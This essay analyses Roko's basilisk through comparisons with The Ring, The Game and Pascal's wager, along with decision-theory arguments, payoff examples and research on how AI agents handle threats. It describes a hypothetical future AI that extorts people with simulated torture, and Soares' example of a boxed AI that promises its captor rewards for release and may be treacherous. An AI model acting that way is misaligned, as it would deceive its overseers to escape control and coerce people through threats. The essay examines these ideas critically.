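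The Game fits the curse version better than the tape does. Players lose just by thinking of The Game, whereas Sadako's victims have to watch something. Nobody can prepare for The Game or refuse to play, and a loser can't get rid of the loss by passing it on. The obvious difference from the curse is that losing does no harm. A meme on the page *Basilisk in loco* uses this difference, casting The Game as the feeble "virgin" and Roko as the mighty "chad", and calls The Game "completely inconsequential". According to the text above the meme, which is more careful than many of the explainers, people who remain unaware of the AI are safe, and the biggest losers are scientists who knew about it and chose not to help.

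People have compared the basilisk to Lovecraft's fiction from the beginning. In 2010, the anonymous RationalWiki editor called the forbidden idea "Cuthulian", a misspelt reference to Lovecraft's monster Cthulhu. Auerbach writes that he planned to compare the basilisk to Lovecraft's stories until he found that Yudkowsky had already likened it to the *Necronomicon*. Yudkowsky's comment on Marginal Revolution three days later was therefore not his first use of the comparison.

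Auerbach and Yudkowsky used the comparison to Lovecraft differently. In Auerbach's reading, Lovecraft's typical hero discovers a forbidden truth and goes insane, so the truth itself does the damage. Yudkowsky focused on how much a person would have to know before anything could happen to him. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction discusses the *Necronomicon* and Suzuki's tape in the same article on harmful information, although a person can watch a short tape by accident but would have to study the book.

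### Pascal's wager and implicit religion

The most common comparison in serious discussions is with Pascal's wager. The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that people should live as Christians even if they doubt that God exists, because what they give up is finite and the reward or punishment is infinite. Any chance that God exists, however small, is then reason enough to do so. Unlike with the curse, hearing about the wager does not create the danger, because if Pascal was right, his readers were already at risk before they opened his book.

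This comparison also treats the basilisk as a calculation that somebody can check. Let *p* be the probability that Roko's AI will exist and punish a certain person for holding back, *T* how bad the punishment would be, and *c* the cost of giving everything away. Giving seems worthwhile if *p* × *T* is greater than *c*, which is true even for a tiny *p* if *T* is large enough. If *p* is one in a billion and *T* is a trillion times *c*, the expected punishment is a thousand times *c*.

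The usual reply to Pascal is that he considered only one god, when there might be another who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, another AI might punish the people who helped, with probability *q*. If its punishment is equally bad, giving everything away has an expected loss of *c* + *q* × *T* and holding back has an expected loss of *p* × *T*, so giving is better only if (*p* − *q*) × *T* is greater than *c*. Someone with no reason to think either AI more likely should set *p* equal to *q*, and he may then as well keep his money, however bad the threatened torture is.

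A MetaFilter commenter, Fists O'Fury, made this objection within half an hour of the post. The commenter suggested that a future AI might punish people for helping because it never wanted to exist, or punish everyone who didn't play a crucial role, whatever they had known, or just like "punishin' stuff". People do come up with rivals to Roko's AI. Ziz LaSota, for example, imagined a coalition of hostile AIs that would torture her for trying to save the world. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that an opposing AI was just as reasonable to imagine, and in 2020 Roko himself said that the basilisk fails for the same reason as Pascal's wager.

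The objection is strong but not conclusive, because *p* and *q* need not be exactly equal and a huge *T* magnifies any difference between them. A frightened reader would still need evidence about whether *p* or *q* is larger, and the retellings don't supply any.

The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* also draws the parallel with Pascal, as does the title of the anthropologist Beth Singler's study, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* Singler examines the thought experiment as an example of implicit religion, a term for secular beliefs and commitments that fill some of the role of a religion in people's lives. Her references include a web page about The Game, Langford's "BLIT" and the Slate article.

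Less academic readers had noticed the same thing. One MetaFilter commenter asked someone to explain thoroughly how an AI that resurrects people to punish their sins differs from God. RationalWiki tells readers that its article will make more sense if they replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". It also compares the basilisk to a voodoo doll, which hurts only people who believe in it. That matches Auerbach's closing remark about who is in danger, but not his comparison to the videotape, which also kills sceptics.

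The singer Grimes's 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood" has a character called Rococo Basilisk, "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence", and the pun later brought her together with Elon Musk. Her 2018 song "We Appreciate Power", in the voice of a girl group that makes propaganda for AI, reverses the curse by rewarding people for hearing it. According to the press release, the future AI overlords will see that anyone who simply listens to the song has supported their message, and will be less likely to delete that person's offspring.

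## Where the argument differs from a curse

In both *The Ring* and Roko's argument, people who know nothing are safe. The tape kills only people who have watched it, and someone who has never heard of existential risk can't be punished for giving too little to reduce it. This similarity helps explain why "don't look" seemed like sensible advice about both.

The tape and the argument differ in who is at risk. The tape threatens everyone who watches it, including Reiko's small son. Under Roko's first description, a donor could be punished without having seen his post, and someone who read all of it could stay safe by giving everything away.

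### Watching a tape and modelling an AI

The curse kills viewers whether or not they believe in it or understand it. Sadako kills sceptics, and Reiko works out how the curse operates only after Ryūji is dead. Belief and understanding matter a great deal in Roko's argument, because nobody has sent the threat and it can influence a person only through that person's own reasoning about the AI. Auerbach conceded something close to this late in his Slate article.

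The listener would therefore have to do more than hear about the AI. She would have to model it accurately, as Alice did by reading Bob's code, so that she expects punishment only if the AI really would punish her. The AI would have to know, perhaps decades later, how she would have responded to a threat. A threat would also have to be able to change her behavior, because the AI gains nothing by threatening someone who won't give in. Very few people could meet even the first condition. As the LessWrong moderator Raemon writes in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), "A human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count."

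Watching the tape sets off the curse, but reading about a future AI sets off nothing comparable. People would first have to build the AI, which they can still prevent. Long after the person had read about it, the AI would then have to reconstruct them from whatever records survive and use computing power to make the copy suffer.

Roko's AI makes its threat to get donors to give more and give sooner, so it has no use for a threat that would not have changed what somebody did. Sadako does not kill to get something from her victims, and Ryūji dies even after Reiko recovers Sadako's body from the well.

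A viewer escapes the curse by copying the tape and showing it to someone else, but passing on Roko's argument frees nobody. Persuading a friend to donate might count as help, but only because of the friend's money. Frightening the friend would achieve nothing. Roko's ways out were to give everything away or to buy his lottery ticket. His critics pointed out that refusing to give in to the threat is a cheaper way out.

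The film's characters learn that they must make a copy, whereas Roko wanted his readers to conclude that nobody should build the AI. Many retellings are closer to the film, because their audience learns that it had better do what the threat demands.

### When a threat would pay

An invented example shows how much depends on the target. Suppose the AI gains 100 if a person helps and loses 1 if it punishes her. Without a threat, she helps with probability 20%. If she helps with probability *h* and the AI punishes her whenever she doesn't, the AI gains 100 × *h* − (1 − *h*) on average.

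| What the AI does | Chance of help | Average value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no threat | 20% | 20 |
| Punishes, and the target responds to credible threats | 50% | 50 − 0.5 = 49.5 |
| Punishes, but the target ignores threats | 20% | 20 − 0.8 = 19.2 |
| Bluffs, and the target cannot tell | 50% | 50 |

Threatening a target who responds yields 49.5 instead of 20. Roko's basic idea was not silly, because a punishment that takes few resources can secure valuable help if it influences people. With these numbers, the threat is worth making if it raises the chance of help from 20% to more than about 20.8%.

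Against a target who ignores threats, the AI gets 19.2, which is less than it would get by leaving her alone. The loss is small, so it matters whether the AI can tell who ignores threats. If it can't and has to treat everyone the same way, it does better by punishing everyone who fails to help, as long as more than about 2.6% of people respond to threats. Someone who refuses to help is protected only if the AI can recognise that she would refuse, or if it has some other reason not to punish.

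Bluffing gives the AI a reason not to carry out the punishment. If people help half the time whether or not the punishment is real, the AI gets 50 points by bluffing and 49.5 by carrying out the threat. The margin is only half a point, so real punishment would become the better choice if the target detected enough bluffs to bring the chance of helping below 49.5%. For a human target, the result depends on whether anyone could detect the bluff at all.

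### Yudkowsky's objections of 2014

Yudkowsky set out his objections on Reddit in 2014, and Raemon still relies on them. The first, which Yudkowsky called the "most blatant obstacle", is that punishing people after the fact uses resources and gains nothing. The same obstacle stops Bob from blackmailing Alice if he follows causal decision theory.

He then explained why this doesn't settle the matter. His own theory was only one of many challenges to the view that rational players always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and most of these challenges also weaken the first objection to the basilisk.

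Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, shows how this works. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains it in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), based on his referee report for a journal that rejected their paper. A causal decision theorist asks what would happen if she chose an act, while a functional decision theorist asks what would happen if the theory recommended that act to everyone who follows it. An AI reasoning this way could ask what its early donors would have foreseen, and done, if its theory recommended punishment. Schwarz objects that nobody has explained how to calculate the answer, since the agent has to imagine that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give.

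Philosophers still disagree about which approach is right. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) examines a series of problems that need no fantastic elements and concludes that causal decision theory handles all of them correctly, including Newcomb's. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes another theory and calls Newcomb's problem "far more controversial" than its main example. If the causal theorists are right, an AI that reasons correctly has no reason to punish anyone for the past. Otherwise, the case against the basilisk must rest on Yudkowsky's other objections.

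The target of the blackmail would need to know the blackmailer about as well as two cooperating players need to know each other. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they tried.

Soares has made the same point about promises. He imagines an AI in a locked box that offers its captor half the universe for its freedom. The captor studies its code, thinks there is a 50% chance that it will keep its word, and lets it out because a quarter of the universe on average seems a good deal. But he would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to him, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its promise. Similarly, a frightened donor's fear depends on what she has read and how anxious she is, and would be just as strong if the AI were never going to punish anybody.

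Yudkowsky's last objection is that the AI would prefer to bluff. A selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma does best when the other player trusts her and she then defects. The blackmailing AI would defect by letting people believe in the torture and not carrying it out. The target would need very detailed knowledge of the AI to rule this out, and Yudkowsky asked why anyone would work to acquire that knowledge when it would only give a blackmailer a reason to follow through.

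A commenter on Raemon's post was unconvinced, writing that torture might slightly raise the probability that people cooperate, and that this could make it worth doing for an AI that badly wants to exist. The invented numbers partly support this, since a rise of less than one percentage point was enough in that example. But for the objection to work, the rise has to come from the punishment itself, not from people's expectation of it. Someone deciding today whether to donate can't observe what an AI will do after it exists, so only her expectation can influence her, and the AI can benefit from that expectation without hurting anyone.

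### Refusing to pay

The usual advice is still to refuse to give in to the threat, as Yudkowsky recommended in his first angry comment in 2010. The reasoning behind this advice favours decision theories in which an agent chooses a general policy instead of judging each demand separately. A policy of giving in may look attractive once a threat exists, but it also encourages others to make threats.

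Yudkowsky gave an example in a different dispute, about agents who race to commit first. Two players have $10 to divide, and he thinks $5 each is fair. The other player demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing if he refuses. Yudkowsky would refuse just often enough to remove the incentive for the demand, accepting with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so the demand gains nothing over asking for a fair share, however early the player committed to it.

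Schwarz thinks a policy of refusal can lead to absurd choices. Suppose exposure would ruin you and a single payment of $1 would prevent it. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay but sometimes makes mistakes, and you know that nothing like this will happen again. Functional decision theory forbids paying, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed in the first place. Schwarz calls that irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

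This is a good objection to refusing blackmail whatever the consequences. It does little to support the basilisk argument, because Schwarz's victim knows that the blackmailer exists and will carry out the threat, and nobody knows this about Roko's AI. Schwarz also favours causal decision theory, under which the AI has no reason to punish people for the past. The argument is harder to dismiss if the target reasons causally and the AI doesn't. If she knew for certain that it would punish her for refusing, she would have an ordinary reason to give in, but Yudkowsky thinks no human has that knowledge.

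Schwarz also describes a way to refuse without any new decision theory. If a person is proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer, refusing is the best choice by her own values. A blackmailer who knew this would leave her alone, because threats would not work on her.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) uses experiments to explore an alternative to refusal for AI agents that receive ordinary threats. In one example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless it leaves the market. The owner could make his AI agent care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and the owner would be unharmed if the agent refused.

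Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of making language models respond to a substitute threat as they would to an ordinary one, using 101 scenarios. Training the model worked much better than instructing it. Breaking the task into steps also worked well. The model first recognised the substitute threat, then translated it into the ordinary one and responded to that. The researchers point out that, unlike a commitment never to give in, this approach does not make the threatener worse off. But the threatener must be able to trust that the agent really has the new goal. All these threats arrive as messages from somebody who already exists, so the experiments are not evidence for or against acausal blackmail.

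### Whether some variant could work

Yudkowsky never claimed to have ruled out every variant, and a worried reader can always ask about a case his published objections don't cover. Raemon reports that about once a month a new LessWrong user posts worries about the basilisk, and that no amount of explanation seems to satisfy them.

The first commenter on Raemon's post agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but raised a more substantial problem: they were "pretty worried" about what happens once AI exists. Two advanced AIs might know each other well enough to overcome the objection about knowledge. If so, the danger would come from how those systems deal with each other, not from a person reading a web page.

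In April 2026, a LessWrong member argued that Yudkowsky had asked for too much knowledge. Most of a superintelligent mind has no bearing on whether it tortures anyone, the member said, and the part that does may be simple enough for a human to follow. The AI might still run through that reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignore the result. The member replied that the human would then have been mistaken to find the reasoning sound. But she can't know whether she is mistaken, which was the original difficulty. Another member suggested writing a program that reasons its way into believing it can be blackmailed, so that people could check each step.

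Andrew Critch has proved theorems about when acausal trade is feasible. In "Acausal normalcy", a 2023 post that Raemon recommends to anxious readers, he says he believes that no powerful information hazards about acausal trade survive clear and careful reasoning. Several people had told him that thinking about the subject had harmed the mental health of people they knew. He attributes the harm mostly to writers focusing too much on the worst possible trades.

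Critch argues that stories about agents who simulate each other are misleading, because simulations take a lot of computation and short proofs can do the same job. One of his examples, Payor's lemma, shows how a group can cooperate without its members simulating each other. Let *x* mean "everyone in the group cooperates", and suppose the members are built to cooperate if they can prove the statement "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". If *x* is provable, then so is this statement, because it follows from *x*. The members then cooperate, which makes *x* true. This reasoning is itself a proof of the statement, so the members cooperate.

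Critch also thinks it is a mistake to picture a single blackmailer. If distant civilisations can reason about one another, there are probably many of them, and they have an interest in general norms, such as asking for consent before entering another's territory. He compares working out these norms to ordinary moral philosophy. He does not expect AIs to discover and obey them automatically, so the norms do not guarantee protection against a cruel AI.

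An anxious reader commented on Raemon's post that the part about proofs had made the idea scarier. This is understandable, because a proof sounds easier to get than a simulation of a superintelligence. But Critch's lemma starts from a known fact about how the members of the group make decisions, and nobody has such a fact about an AI that does not exist yet. Critch's post gives an expert's considered opinion that the hazard is not real, but it does not prove that every possible variant fails.

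### How a warning became a demand

In October 2015, when LessWrong lifted its ban, Rob Bensinger tried to correct the public account of Roko's post. He complained that people had turned Roko's argument against building the AI into a demand to help build it.

Bensinger traced the mistake to confusing a conditional statement with an argument. Someone who says "if we build this AI, it will torture people" may want everyone to prepare for it, oppose building it, or have no view on whether anyone will build it. Roko's post was dense, and Yudkowsky deleted it along with the comments in which Roko clarified his position. Bensinger suspected that people then replaced the missing explanation with the most similar religious idea, a god who demands service.

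RationalWiki introduced the basilisk as an argument "used" to persuade people to accept certain ideas about AI, or even to donate money. Bensinger pointed out that nobody had ever named a person who used it this way, but other outlets repeated the claim. Business Insider gave the moral of the story as "You better help the robots make the world a better place", and the website Outer Places wrote that Roko wanted everyone to work to appease an all-powerful AI. Bensinger thought this was unfair as well as inaccurate, because using a bad argument to extort money is much more serious than owning a blog where somebody once posted one.

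At least one person has since drawn the conclusion that critics attributed to Roko. The LessWrong member who wrote in April 2026 claimed, in a post with a score of minus eight, that a rational person who had already thought about the basilisk in depth would choose to speed up AI progress to avoid the worst of the torture.

The reversed version still circulates. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a July 2026 blog post, quotes Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, in which the basilisk offers to spare people who work to create it as fast as possible. The blogger calls this a "belief" that is "even more unhinged than it sounds" and traces it to the website of Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
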